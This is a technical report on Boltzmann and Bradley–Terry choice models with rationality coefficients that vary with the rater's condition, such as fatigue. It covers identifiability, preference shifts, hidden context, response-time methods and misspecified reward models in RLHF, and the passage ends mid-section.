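# State-dependent rationality coefficients in Boltzmann models of human choice

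## The Boltzmann choice model and its rationality coefficient

A reward function gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that a person values more. Engineers need one to train robots and language models by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error toward higher reward. Because reward functions are hard to write by hand, many engineers infer them from human choices. A person, called the rater, sees two options, such as two answers to a question or two paths for a robot arm, and picks the better one. After many comparisons, a learning algorithm fits the reward function that makes the observed picks most likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chat assistants, uses this procedure.

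Raters make mistakes, so the algorithm needs an assumption about how often they pick the worse option. The usual assumption has one adjustable number, the rationality coefficient, written β. At β = 0 the rater picks at random, and as β increases, the rater picks the higher-reward option more consistently. Most applied work treats β as a constant. But the same person may well choose less consistently after six hours of comparing answers, after drinking, or while distracted. Models with a state-dependent coefficient let β change with conditions like these.

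### From reward gaps to choice probabilities

Write r(A) and r(B) for the rewards of two options and Δ = r(A) − r(B) for the reward gap between them. The Bradley–Terry model, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952, gives the probability that the rater picks A over B:

P(A over B) = σ(βΔ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. It equals 50% at zero and approaches 100% for large positive numbers and 0% for large negative ones. The product βΔ is the logarithm of the odds that the person chooses A.

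Suppose A is better by a gap of 1. A rater with β = 2 picks A with probability σ(2), about 88%. A rater with β = 0.5 picks A with probability σ(0.5), about 62%, and would need a gap of 4 to reach 88%. Some authors instead use the temperature, 1/β, which is 0.5 for the consistent rater and 2 for the noisy one.

The same idea extends to any number of options. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use the general form, which borrows its name from the Boltzmann distribution in physics:

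P(c) = exp(β·r(c)) / (sum of exp(β·r(c′)) over all options c′)

With two options, dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(β·r(A)) gives the Bradley–Terry formula. With three options worth 2, 1 and 0, a rater with β = 2 picks them about 87%, 12% and 1.6% of the time, while a rater with β = 0.5 picks them about 51%, 31% and 19% of the time. In the model, the odds between the best and middle options are the same whether or not the worst is available, but this may not be true of people's choices.

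Jeon and colleagues wanted the general form because much human behaviour is a choice from a set of options that is never written down. For example, a person who demonstrates a task chooses one of the available paths, and a person who switches a robot off chooses that over letting it continue. The coefficient β therefore applies to much more than side-by-side comparisons.

### Two justifications of the formula

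Economists usually derive the formula from random utility. The rater perceives each of the rewards r(A) and r(B) with a random error and picks whichever option looks better at that moment. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) states that if the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the choice probabilities take the Boltzmann form. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) explains why this holds for two options. The difference between two independent Gumbel errors follows a logistic distribution, whose cumulative curve is σ. A wins whenever the errors favour B by less than the reward gap Δ, which happens with probability σ(Δ/τ), where τ is the scale of the errors and equals the temperature, 1/β.

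On this reading, β determines the spread of the errors in units of reward. Lecture notes from EPFL give the variance of each error as π²/(6μ²), where μ is the economists' symbol for β. At β = 2 the standard deviation is about 0.64, compared with a reward gap of 1. At β = 0.5 it is about 2.6, so the errors often outweigh the gap. Researchers use the Gumbel distribution largely for convenience, because it yields a formula that one can write down and differentiate. Normally distributed errors give the older Thurstone model, which makes the same assumption about perception.

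Jeon and colleagues offer a different argument that doesn't rely on an account of perception. They start from Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, or settle for an option that is good enough. They assume that the rater's choices fall short of the best available reward by some amount ε on average. Many patterns of choice have the same average error. For example, with the same three options worth 2, 1 and 0 and an average error of about 0.15, the rater could pick the best option 85% of the time and the middle one 15%, or the best 92.5% and the worst 7.5%. Under the principle of maximum entropy, the modeller chooses the most spread-out distribution with the right average, because any other would assume knowledge that the modeller lacks. In this example, that is the Boltzmann distribution with β = 2, which gives the same probabilities as before, 87%, 12% and 1.6%.

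For a given set of options, each level of average error ε corresponds to exactly one β. As ε goes to zero, β goes to infinity. When ε equals the error of a random chooser, β is zero, and a larger error makes β negative, which describes a rater who favors the worse options. The same ε can correspond to a different β when the options change. An average error of 0.12 means β ≈ 2 when two options lie one unit apart and β ≈ 1.4 when they lie two units apart. If a rater's average error stays constant across sets of options, no single β describes that rater.

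The random-utility argument is a claim about how people perceive value, and experiments could refute it. The maximum-entropy argument is about what a modeller who knows only the average error may assume, so it is not evidence that people actually err in this pattern. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) collects further motivations for the formula, while *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) acknowledges its mathematical appeal but calls for richer models of how people choose. Either argument can support a coefficient that varies. For example, fatigue would lower β if it made perception noisier, which raises τ, or if it made people settle for less, which raises ε.

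### The usual practice: one constant

Applied work seldom lets β vary. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that earlier papers either leave β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or fix it at a heuristic value for every kind of feedback. Newer papers do the same. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, write the choice probability as σ of the reward gap with no coefficient, and describe the model as standard. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff* introduces a noise scale τ but sets it to 1 "for simplicity". An influential 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues did allow for careless raters. According to the *Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, it assumes that the rater follows the formula in 90%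 of cases and answers at random in the rest. This caps accuracy at 95% however wide the reward gap is, but the 10% rate of random answers is also a constant.

Assuming β = 1 does little damage when every choice shares the same β. If the true value is 2, the learner recovers every reward doubled, which leaves their ranking unchanged. Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* explains that economists also commonly normalise the scale to 1, because only its product with the other coefficients can be inferred from choices. It adds that the scale still exists, which is worth remembering when applying the model in a specific context.

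Pooling choices made at different rationality coefficients distorts the inferred rewards. Suppose two options have a true reward gap of 1. A learner that assumes β = 1 infers a gap of 2 from a rater's answers when the rater is fresh (β = 2), but a gap of 0.5 when the same rater is tired (β = 0.5). Pairs that happened to come up late in the day then look like near ties, and rescaling all the rewards by a single factor can't correct this.

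### A coefficient that varies

Let z stand for the rater's condition, the temporary state of the person at the moment of choosing. In practice z is a short list of numbers: hours into the shift, blood alcohol level, a 1 or a 0 for whether the rater was doing something else at the time. The choice model becomes

P(A over B, given z) = σ(β(z)Δ), for example with β(z) = exp(w·z)

where w·z is a weighted sum of the entries of z, and the weights w are for the learner to estimate. Say z holds a constant 1 and the number of hours worked, with weights 0.69 and −0.23. A rater who has just started has β = 2 and picks the better of two options with a gap of 1 about 88% of the time. After three hours β is 1 and the figure is 73%. After six hours β is 0.5 and the figure is 62%.

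The exponential keeps β positive whatever the weights are. It also makes effects multiply, so each hour in the example reduces the coefficient by about a fifth. If every weight except the one on the constant is zero, the model reduces to the ordinary one with a fixed β, which makes the fixed model easy to test against the varying one. Ruling out negative values is a substantive choice, however, because the model then cannot represent a rater who systematically reports the reverse of the shared ranking. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes models that give such a rater a negative coefficient.

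The reward gap Δ does not depend on z, so the model assumes that the rater has the same preferences in every condition and that z affects only how reliably the rater expresses them.

### What the coefficient can depend on

"State-dependent" is an ambiguous phrase in this literature, because researchers have tied β to at least four different things.

The rationality coefficient can vary with the rater's identity. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) gives each person i a separate coefficient β_i, and the models in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* combine a coefficient for each annotator with scores that all annotators share. A careful person gets a high coefficient, which stays the same even on days when they choose less carefully.

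Another is the state of the environment, meaning the situation inside the task. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces β with a function β(s), because a person may act well in some parts of a task and clumsily in others. Lerner uses a weighted sum of features, with no exponential, and mentions that such a model could instead be based on a person's attention, knowledge and mood. The work is preliminary. The fitting procedure recovered the coefficients of artificial agents in a small simulated grid world, but those agents were built to follow the model, and Lerner reports no results on people.

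The coefficient can also vary with the comparison. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, starts from rational inattention, the economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of information against the effort of getting it. In that theory β is the inverse of this effort, so it drops when the difference between options is hard to see. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the options are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is hidden, as when one of two fluent answers contains a subtle falsehood. Raters may split near 50–50 on both, and fitting a model with constant β then gives a small difference in value in both cases. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, likewise set β for each comparison, using a language model to assess likely bias. β can also depend on the type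 of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues expect different noise in demonstrations than in comparisons, and measure each on calibration tasks whose reward they know in advance.

The last factor is the rater's condition, the z in the formula above and the main subject of this report. Unlike identity, it changes within one person. It also differs from the other two factors, because a rater may be rested on Monday and exhausted on Friday while comparing the same pair of options in the same task. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, make the general case for modelling it, arguing that models of human feedback should be personal, contextual and dynamic. They object that most models in use are static, although a user's energy and motivation may change during the interaction. Their position paper fits no model but lists research questions, including whether such changes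 can be measured and predicted as they happen. The *Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also names fatigue as a likely cause of changes in β and leaves the estimation to future work.

Work on identity, environment and comparisons is still useful because the same mathematics applies. An analyst can treat one rater's morning and evening sessions as coming from two raters and apply a method built for differences between people. The assumption of a shared reward can still fail, but it is arguably safer here, since two sessions from one person probably have more in common than sessions from two strangers.

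### Noise and preference shift

A rater choosing between a long answer and a short one has β = 2 when she is fresh. If the long answer's reward is higher by 1, she picks it 88% of the time when fresh and 62% of the time when tired. She may have become noisier, with β falling to 0.5. Or β may still be 2, but tiredness may have made reading a chore and given short answers an extra 0.75 of reward for her. The reward gap is then 0.25, and σ(2 × 0.25) is also 62%. This second possibility is a preference shift, meaning that the condition has changed what she favours.

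We cannot distinguish the two explanations from that one pair, but their predictions quickly diverge on other pairs. The table gives the chance that she picks the long answer.

| Pair | Fresh | Tired, with more noise | Tired, with a shift toward short answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer better by 1 | 88% | 62% | 62% |
| Equally good | 50% | 50% | 18% |
| Short answer better by 1 | 12% | 38% | 3% |

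Added noise pulls every probability toward 50% but never past it. A shift pushes all of them in one direction and can reverse which option the majority chooses. Xing's version of the model includes both effects by setting the log-odds to η + βΔ, where β scales the reward gap Δ and η covers defaults, presentation order and salience. A tired rater may show both effects, and if the model allows only β to vary, the fitted β will absorb the shift imperfectly.

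Susceptibility to a bias is therefore hard to capture with β, because a bias has a direction and so behaves more like a shift than like noise. Horter and colleagues lower β on comparisons that a bias probably affected. This gives those comparisons less weight in the fit, but they still pull it in the wrong direction.

A preference shift is also not always an error. If the tired rater is judging answers for her own use in the evening, she may want shorter ones then, and a good assistant should learn that. If she is paid to judge on behalf of other people, the same shift biases the data. The designer cannot tell from the choices alone which case applies, and has to decide whose preferences, and in what condition, the reward function should capture.

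## Theory: what choices reveal about reward and rationality together

Joint estimation means fitting the rewards and the rationality coefficients from the same choices. This is difficult because the log-odds of a choice are the product of the rationality coefficient β(z) and the reward difference Δ, and choices reveal only the product. How much a learner can recover about each factor depends on which pairs the raters compare in which conditions.

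### The missing unit of reward

Suppose a rater picks A over B 88% of the time, so the log-odds are 2. The reward gap could be 1 and the coefficient 2, or the gap 4 and the coefficient 0.5. More answers about the same pair in the same condition improve the estimate of their product but don't help separate the two. Xing proves this using Fisher information, which measures how much an answer narrows down an unknown quantity. When both factors are unknown, the information matrix has rank one, so the answers constrain only the product.

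More items and more conditions help, but one ambiguity always remains. Multiply every reward by a positive constant c and divide every coefficient by c. Then

(β(z)/c) × (cΔ) = β(z)Δ

for every pair and every condition, so all the choice probabilities stay the same. No quantity of choices can determine c.

Researchers therefore pick a unit by convention. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) models reward as a weighted sum of several components and requires the weights to add up to one. If the fit gives 1.5 for one component and 0.5 for another, the coefficient is their sum, 2, and the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026), which estimates a coefficient for each crowdworker, centres the rewards on zero and rescales them to a root-mean-square of 1. The two conventions can give different coefficients for the same data, so "β = 2" means little without the unit of reward.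 But if a rater's coefficient is four times as high when fresh as when tired, that ratio holds in any unit, provided that both conditions use the same one.

*Finding the Signal in the Spam* also allows negative coefficients, down to −1. Then c can also be negative, because reversing the sign of every reward and every coefficient leaves the choices unchanged. The learner therefore needs a further assumption, for example that most raters favour the better option.

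### When the data identify the ratio

The ratio of the rationality coefficients is easiest to find when raters judge the same pair in both conditions. If they pick A over B 88% of the time when fresh and 62% when tired, the log-odds are about 2 and 0.5. The reward gap between A and B is the same in both conditions, so it cancels when we divide the log-odds, and the ratio of the coefficients is about 4.

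This argument works only if the rewards are the same in both conditions. *Relatively Rational* (Yamagata, Oberkofler and colleagues, 2024) similarly assumes that different people share the same rewards. Its method can then identify the ratios between their coefficients from choices alone, without a calibration task.

The comparisons must also overlap, although fresh and tired raters don't have to judge the same pair. Suppose fresh raters compare A with B and B with C, with log-odds of 2 and 1, and tired raters compare only A with C, with log-odds of 0.75. In the model, log-odds add up along a chain, so fresh raters would have log-odds of 3 for A over C, and the ratio is again 3/0.75 = 4. If the tired raters had compared only C with a fourth item D, which the fresh raters never judged, the ratio could be anything.

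Some overlapping pairs give more information about β than others. A pair with equal rewards gives none, because its log-odds are zero in every condition. A pair with a huge gap gives almost none, because almost everyone picks the better option. In Xing's formulas, when the gap is known, one answer gives Δ²q(1−q) of information about β, where q is the probability of picking the better option. This is largest when q is about 92%. Answers given at a low β are also less informative about the rewards. For two options of nearly equal reward, an answer given at β = 0.5 carries a sixteenth of the information of one given at β = 2, since information about the gap grows with the square of β.

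A calibration task can supply the missing unit as well as the ratio because its rewards are known. This works only if the rater has the same coefficient on the calibration task as on the real one.

### Counting unknowns

Raters might, for example, compare three items, A, B and C, in two conditions. In the model, the log-odds of A over C equal the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C, so each condition has two independent log-odds, for four in total. The unknowns are the two reward gaps and the ratio of the coefficients, since the unit of reward is arbitrary. With four measurements and three unknowns, the data can contradict the model.

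The contradiction would appear if the log-odds in the two conditions were not proportional. Because the reward gaps are the same in both conditions, the tired raters' log-odds must equal the fresh raters' log-odds times a single constant, β(tired)/β(fresh). Suppose fresh raters have log-odds of 2 on A over B and 1 on B over C, so they pick A over B 88% of the time and B over C 73% of the time. If tired raters have log-odds of 0.5 on A over B, they must have log-odds of 0.25 on B over C and pick B 56% of the time. If they instead pick B over C 73% of the time, as they did when fresh, then tiredness had a large effect on the first comparison and none on the second, which no value of β(tired) can produce.

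With m items and k conditions, there are (k − 1)(m − 2) such checks, so two items give none and ten items in two conditions give eight. But the checks need a lot of data. With 100 answers per pair in each condition, the 73% in the example would be about three standard errors from the predicted 56%. If tired raters picked B over C 62% of the time, the discrepancy would be only about one standard error and easy to miss.

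A failed check doesn't show why proportionality failed. Preferences may have shifted, as with the tired rater who starts to favour short answers. Her log-odds on the three pairs change from 2, 0 and −2 to 0.5, −1.5 and −3.5, and multiplying by a constant can't turn 0 into −1.5. But proportionality would also fail if tiredness left her preferences unchanged and lowered β most on the comparisons that need careful reading.

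Xing shows that a model with a separate coefficient for each pair is too flexible, because any set of rewards that agrees with the majority choice on each pair then fits the data perfectly. If each pair can also have its own default η, every set of rewards fits. The proportionality test is informative only because β can vary with the rater's condition but not with the pair.

The test also can't detect a preference shift that scales all rewards equally. A tired rater might care a quarter as much about everything, with β unchanged at 2. Every reward gap would shrink to a quarter of its size, and the choice probabilities would be the same as if the rewards had stayed fixed and β had fallen to 0.5. The difference doesn't matter if the designer only wants to rank the options, but it does if the designer has to weigh the rater's rewards against something outside the comparisons, such as the cost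 of producing a better answer. A rater who had only become noisier would benefit from the better answer as much as before, whereas one who cared less would benefit less. Using the same unit of reward in both conditions assumes that the rater became noisier.

### Lerner's model: a coefficient for each state of the environment

The ambiguity is worse when β depends on the situation inside the task. In Lerner's model, a person chooses a path through a series of states, and the probability of a path follows

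P(path) ∝ exp(sum of β(s)·r(s) over the states s on the path)

The reward and the rationality coefficient are both weighted sums of the same features of the state, such as its distance from a wall, but each has its own set of weights.

Here β(s) multiplies each state's reward before the sum, so it can change which path the model favors as well as how noisy the choice is. Suppose one path passes through a state worth 3 where β is 0.5, and another passes through a state worth 1 where β is 2. The products are 1.5 and 2, so the model predicts that the person takes the worse path 62% of the time. A positive coefficient that depends on the rater's condition can't make the worse path more likely than the better one, because it multiplies the whole reward gap by the same number.

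With data from one person, the learner can identify only the product β(s)·r(s). Swapping the two sets of weights leaves every product unchanged, so the learner can't tell which set describes what the person wants and which describes how rational the person is in each state. Lerner calls the parameters redundant in this case and concludes that the model cannot generalise from training on one person.

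Lerner's remedy is to use several people who share a reward but have different coefficients, so that the reward is the factor common to all their products. This depends on β(s) and r(s) being weighted sums. If they could be arbitrary functions, one could multiply each state's reward by a different constant and divide everyone's coefficient in that state by that state's constant. The choices would not change, but the ranking of the states could. Sharing a reward is therefore enough when the model has a single coefficient for each condition, but not when the coefficient can vary freely from state to state.

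Lerner planned to test the model on recordings of 88 people playing Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, but did not manage to run the experiments. One would have checked whether the rewards the model learned led to better play than rewards learned with a constant β. Another would have tested the shared-reward assumption by asking people which recorded run best achieved the goal. The evidence for the model is therefore still the small simulation with artificial agents. Lerner also notes that the fitting procedure treats a person's runs as independent, which would be wrong if people became more skilled during data collection. It would also be wrong if they got tired.

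### Two ways of ignoring the rater's condition

Suppose a learner doesn't record the condition and fits one coefficient to all the data. Half of the answers on every pair come from raters with β = 2 and half from raters with β = 0.5. On a pair with a reward gap of 1, the two groups pick the better option 88% and 62% of the time, which averages to 75%, or log-odds of about 1.11. On a pair with a gap of 3, they pick it 99.8% and 82% of the time, which averages to 91%, or log-odds of about 2.28. The pooled log-odds are therefore in a ratio of about 2 to 1, although the true gaps are in a ratio of 3 to 1.

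The mixture compresses large gaps because the tired raters make nearly all the mistakes on easy pairs. The pooled log-odds grow at 1.25 per unit of reward for very small gaps, which is the average of the two coefficients, but at only 0.5 per unit for very large gaps, which is the tired raters' rate. Pooling preserves the order of the options, since both groups favour the better option and a larger gap always gives a higher pooled percentage.

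In this mixture, a reward gap of 2 gives pooled log-odds of about 1.79. If three items are worth 0, 1 and 3, the log-odds for the steps from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 3 add up to 2.89, but the log-odds for comparing 0 with 3 directly are 2.28. No single set of rewards can reproduce all three log-odds. Xing looked for inconsistencies of this type in 15,001 votes on 32 language models from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. They made up 4.2% of the weighted variation in the log-odds, compared with 2.5% expected from sampling noise alone, a difference significant at the 1% level. The effect on the fit was small, and because the votes combine many users and prompts, differences in taste could have produced it just as well as differences in attention.

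The damage is much greater when the condition determines which pairs a rater sees. Let the true rewards be Y = 0, Z = 0.5 and X = 1. Tired raters with β = 0.5 compare X with Y, and alert raters with β = 2 compare Z with Y.

| Comparison | Rater's condition | True gap | Picks the better option | Gap inferred with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X over Y | Tired | 1 | 62% | 0.5 |
| Z over Y | Alert | 0.5 | 73% | 1 |

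A learner with a fixed coefficient wrongly ranks Z above X. More answers of the same kind won't correct this, because the learner fits two gaps to two log-odds, and the wrong rewards fit perfectly however much data arrives. Recording the raters' conditions would not be enough either, because the learner would then have three unknowns and only two measurements.

One extra comparison would expose the mistake. If tired raters compared X with Z, they would pick X 56% of the time, while the fixed model predicts 38%. Alternatively, if alert raters compared X with Y, they would pick X 88% of the time, which gives the ratio of the coefficients and therefore the correct ranking. An annotation project could easily lack such comparisons, for example if it has a set task order that always puts one type of question at the end of the day. Randomising the order and repeating some pairs at different times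 would prevent this.

Even when raters compare every pair, the fitted ranking can be wrong if the learner doesn't check the fit. In an example from Xing, A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the majority is right about every pair, but raters pay close attention to B against C and little to the other two pairs. In one version, 88% choose B over C, but only 60% choose A over B and 60% choose A over C. The fitted model ranks B first because B's large win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A. A diagnostic check would find the problem, since the log-odds of A over C do not equal the sum of the log-odds of A over B and B over C, but the fitting procedure returns a ranking even if nobody runs the check.

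### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give a more general result about what the fixed-coefficient learner converges to. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects raters' choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or an unrecorded condition z. With unlimited data and pairs drawn uniformly at random, the fitted rewards rank the options by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an option beats each of the others.

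At the best fit of the Bradley–Terry model, each option's predicted average win rate equals its observed win rate. A higher fitted reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so the fitted rewards put the options in the same order as their observed win rates.

If the condition changes only β and is unrelated to which pair the rater sees, the better of two options has the higher Borda count, because it does better against every opponent in every condition. That is why the 50:50 mixture kept the right order. The result doesn't cover cases where tired and alert raters see different pairs, because the pairs are then not a uniform sample within each condition.

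With a preference shift, the Borda count can differ from the ranking a designer might want. Suppose a rater makes 60% of her comparisons when fresh and the rest when tired. She prefers long answers by 0.1 when fresh and short ones by 1 when tired, so on average she prefers short answers by 0.34. But in the hidden-context model she always picks what she prefers at that moment, so long answers win 60% of the comparisons and rank first by Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot that learns to leave out information about grants for low-income students because most of its users are high-income and mildly prefer other content.

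They also show that an option's Borda count is its percentile rank averaged over contexts, whereas its expected reward is the average of the rewards themselves. A percentile can't go above 100, so strong preferences lose much of their weight. They prove that no method using only such comparisons can always recover the ranking by average reward, even with unlimited data.

A learner can at least look for signs of hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues train reward models that output a spread of possible rewards for each answer instead of a single number, then calculate what share of the variation the answer explains. In their test dataset, raters judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. One version of their model explained 89% of the variation on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% when they combined the two without labels. Fatigue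 would presumably be harder to spot than a change of instructions. A learner also can't tell from a low figure whether a rater has become noisier or their preferences have shifted.

### What response times could add

Since choices reveal only the product of the rationality coefficient and the reward gap, researchers have looked for a second measurement, most often how long the rater takes. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, build on the finding that people decide faster when the options are further apart in value. In their model, the rater perceives a noisy version v of the reward gap and picks an option according to the sign of v. The rater's response time is r(|v|), where r, which they call the chronometric function, gives shorter times for larger perceived gaps.

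Their main theorem needs no assumption about the shape of the noise. Without one, choices alone can't show which option has the higher average reward, because a rater who usually chooses Y could still have a few very strong impressions in favour of X. Very strong impressions produce fast choices, so response times can reveal them. If, for every time limit, the rater has chosen X within that limit at least as often as Y, then X has the higher average reward.

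In the example with X, Y and Z, Z ranked above X because of the usual assumption in economics that noise has the same distribution for every pair, which amounts to a constant β. Another result from Alós-Ferrer and colleagues needs only the weaker assumption that the noise is symmetric. If raters pick the better option with probability p, the analyst finds the (1−p)/p percentile of the response times for choices of that option. A shorter time at this percentile means a larger reward gap.

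The percentile works because the response time at that percentile does not depend on the amount of noise. Perceived gaps are spread symmetrically around the true gap Δ, so they exceed 2Δ as often as they fall below zero. The rater picks the worse option when the perceived gap is below zero, which happens with probability 1 − p. Perceived gaps above 2Δ therefore also have probability 1 − p, and they produce the fastest (1−p)/p of the correct choices. The slowest of these takes time r(2Δ), which does not depend on β.

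In the example, tired raters pick X over Y 62% of the time, so the analyst looks at the 61st percentile of their response times. Alert raters pick Z over Y 73% of the time, so the analyst looks at the 37th percentile of theirs. If r(v) = 1/v, these times are 0.5 for X against Y and 1 for Z against Y. The shorter time means that X has the larger lead over Y, so the analyst correctly ranks X above Z, although nobody compared them directly.

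All of this requires the same chronometric function in both conditions, and fatigue may well change it. If tired raters take three times as long at every perceived gap, the time for X against Y rises from 0.5 to 1.5, and Z ranks first again. Any slowdown of more than a factor of two has this effect in the example. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that their main criterion still holds with extra noise in response times, provided the noise comes from an independent source and does not systematically reverse the link between gaps and speed. Fatigue is not independent in this sense, because it changes choices and response times together.

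The drift-diffusion model, widely used in psychology, helps clarify what response times can and can't separate. The rater accumulates noisy evidence until the total reaches +b and they choose A, or −b and they choose B. The evidence drifts toward the better option at a rate v that depends on the reward gap. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) gives the probability of choosing A as σ(2bv). If the drift equals the reward gap, β = 2b, so the coefficient measures how much evidence the rater waits for. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) describes b as the rater's caution, since a higher value makes decisions slower but more consistent.

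The model also gives the average response time, (b/v)·tanh(bv), in its own units. If a rater's accuracy on a pair falls from 88% to 62%, several changes could be responsible, and they would lead to different average response times.

| What has changed | b | v | Picks the better option | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fresh rater) | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| The rater is less cautious | 0.25 | 1 | 62% | 0.06 |
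| The rater gathers evidence less efficiently | 1 | 0.25 | 62% | 0.98 |
| The rater cares less about the difference | 1 | 0.25 | 62% | 0.98 |

Response times easily distinguish a hasty rater from one who sees little difference between the options, which choices alone can't do, as Echenique and colleagues also point out. But the last two rows are identical. Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, describe a common version of the model in which the drift is the reward gap times a separate coefficient. If tiredness lowers that coefficient, the choices and the response times both match those of a rater who cares less. So this test, like the one on log-odds, can't detect a proportional change. Whether response times help with fatigue therefore depends on whether fatigue mainly makes people hasty or mainly makes their thinking less efficient, which is a question for experiments.

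Existing methods mostly assume that this problem does not arise, because they were designed for other problems. Echenique and colleagues aim to estimate the average preference of many anonymous raters with different tastes. They assume that all raters have the same b, which they equate with a common temperature, but acknowledge that caution may vary between raters or over time. On samples of 5,000 choices between a smaller payment now and a larger one later, their estimate was slightly closer to the target than that of a model using only choices, with a cosine similarity of about 0.998 compared with 0.993 to 0.994. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) goes further and sets b to ½ for everyone, which makes every coefficient equal to 1. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) trains its model so that small errors in the response-time model do not bias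 the rewards, but a slowdown over a whole afternoon may cause a larger error.

Xing's reanalysis of a laboratory experiment estimates how much information response times and choices carry under good conditions. Twenty-five people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle, in 31,854 trials. Their average response time was 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single response time carried 0.035 bits of information about the size of the difference, while a single choice carried 0.0001 bits. Both figures are small, so a learner would need to combine many answers. The conditions were good because the task was perceptual, the experimenter set the differences, and the participants did not have to read anything.

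A rater comparing two long answers spends much of the time reading, and may slow down because the text is difficult or a message arrived. Kaufmann and colleagues call response times a noisy and confounded measure of preference strength. One precaution would be to compare response times only within a session, so that a general slowdown affects all of them about equally. To compare sessions, the learner would still need some pairs that the rater judged in both.

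## Theory: when a low coefficient hides a wrong reward model

The calculations so far assumed that the learner's reward model can represent what the rater cares about. If the model leaves something out, choices that follow the rater's preferences can look like mistakes. A Boltzmann model can account for mistakes only through a lower β, so the fitted coefficient falls even if the rater is no noisier. As Horter and colleagues note, the standard interpretation attributes departures from the reward to uniform random noise and has no separate category for systematic ones.

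### An omitted feature

Suppose raters compare pairs of answers, and the reward model scores only how complete each answer is. The raters also care about tone. In every pair, one answer is more complete by a modelled gap of 1, and the raters have a true β of 1. On half of the pairs the more complete answer also has the better tone, which adds 2 to the gap. On the other half it has the worse tone, which subtracts 2. The raters therefore respond to gaps of 3 and −1, and the share of the time that they pick the more complete answer is

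½ × σ(3) + ½ × σ(−1) = ½ × 95% + ½ × 27% = 61%

The log-odds of 61% are about 0.45, and the modelled gap is 1, so the fitted β is about 0.45.

Measured against their own preferences, the raters do much better. They pick the answer they prefer 95% of the time when tone and completeness agree and 73% of the time when the two conflict, or 84% overall. The learner still ranks the more complete answer first on every pair, so it is wrong on the half of the pairs where the raters prefer the other one. This error is more than a change in the unit of reward, which would be harmless, and collecting more choices from well-rested raters won't correct it.

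The result is unsurprising under the random-utility derivation, because the error terms can represent anything that influences the choice but is missing from the reward. This includes differences in tone as well as lapses of attention.

A fitted coefficient that rises with the modelled gap is one clue that the reward model is wrong. If the modelled gap is 3 instead of 1, the raters respond to gaps of 5 and 1, pick the more complete answer 86% of the time, and appear to have a β of 0.61. With a mixture of tired and alert raters, the log-odds per unit of reward instead fall as the gap grows. The clue is weak in practice because it relies on the modelled gaps being right.

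A low fitted β at least makes the learner less confident in its wrong reward function. Ghosal and colleagues found in simulations that setting β too low harms reward inference less than setting it too high. They also proved that when a person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. Their simulated people followed the Boltzmann model, but the same reasoning suggests that a learner whose reward model is missing a feature should avoid a high β. Some robots treat a low fitted β as a sign that a feature is missing.

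### A false effect of the rater's condition

Now suppose the day shift compares answers to programming questions, where tone adds or subtracts 1, and the night shift compares answers to health questions from worried users, where tone adds or subtracts 2. All raters have a true β of 1. Day raters pick the more complete answer 88% of the time when tone agrees and 50% when it conflicts. The average is 69%, which gives a fitted β of 0.80. Night raters have a fitted β of 0.45, as before. An analyst who includes the shift in z would conclude that night work reduces β by 44%.

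The mistake also affects the reward estimate. The information an answer provides about a small reward gap grows with the square of β, so the learner would treat a night answer on a close pair as about a third as informative as a day answer, even though the night answers are the most informative about tone.

Assigning prompts to shifts at random removes the false effect, because both shifts then see the same mix. The estimates are still wrong, though. Suppose both shifts see the health questions and night work really does halve β, from 1 to 0.5. Night raters then pick the more complete answer 82% of the time when tone agrees and 38% when it conflicts, for an average of 60%. Their fitted β is 0.40, compared with 0.45 for the day shift, so the fitted value falls by only about an eighth when the true value halves. The fall is small because extra noise makes raters pick the more complete answer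 less often when tone agrees and more often when it conflicts, and the two changes nearly cancel.

### Putting the condition into the reward model

A designer worried about preference shifts might give the reward model z as an input, so that the same answer can have different rewards for a fresh rater and a tired one. This can cause the opposite error, where the model fits noise as if it were preference.

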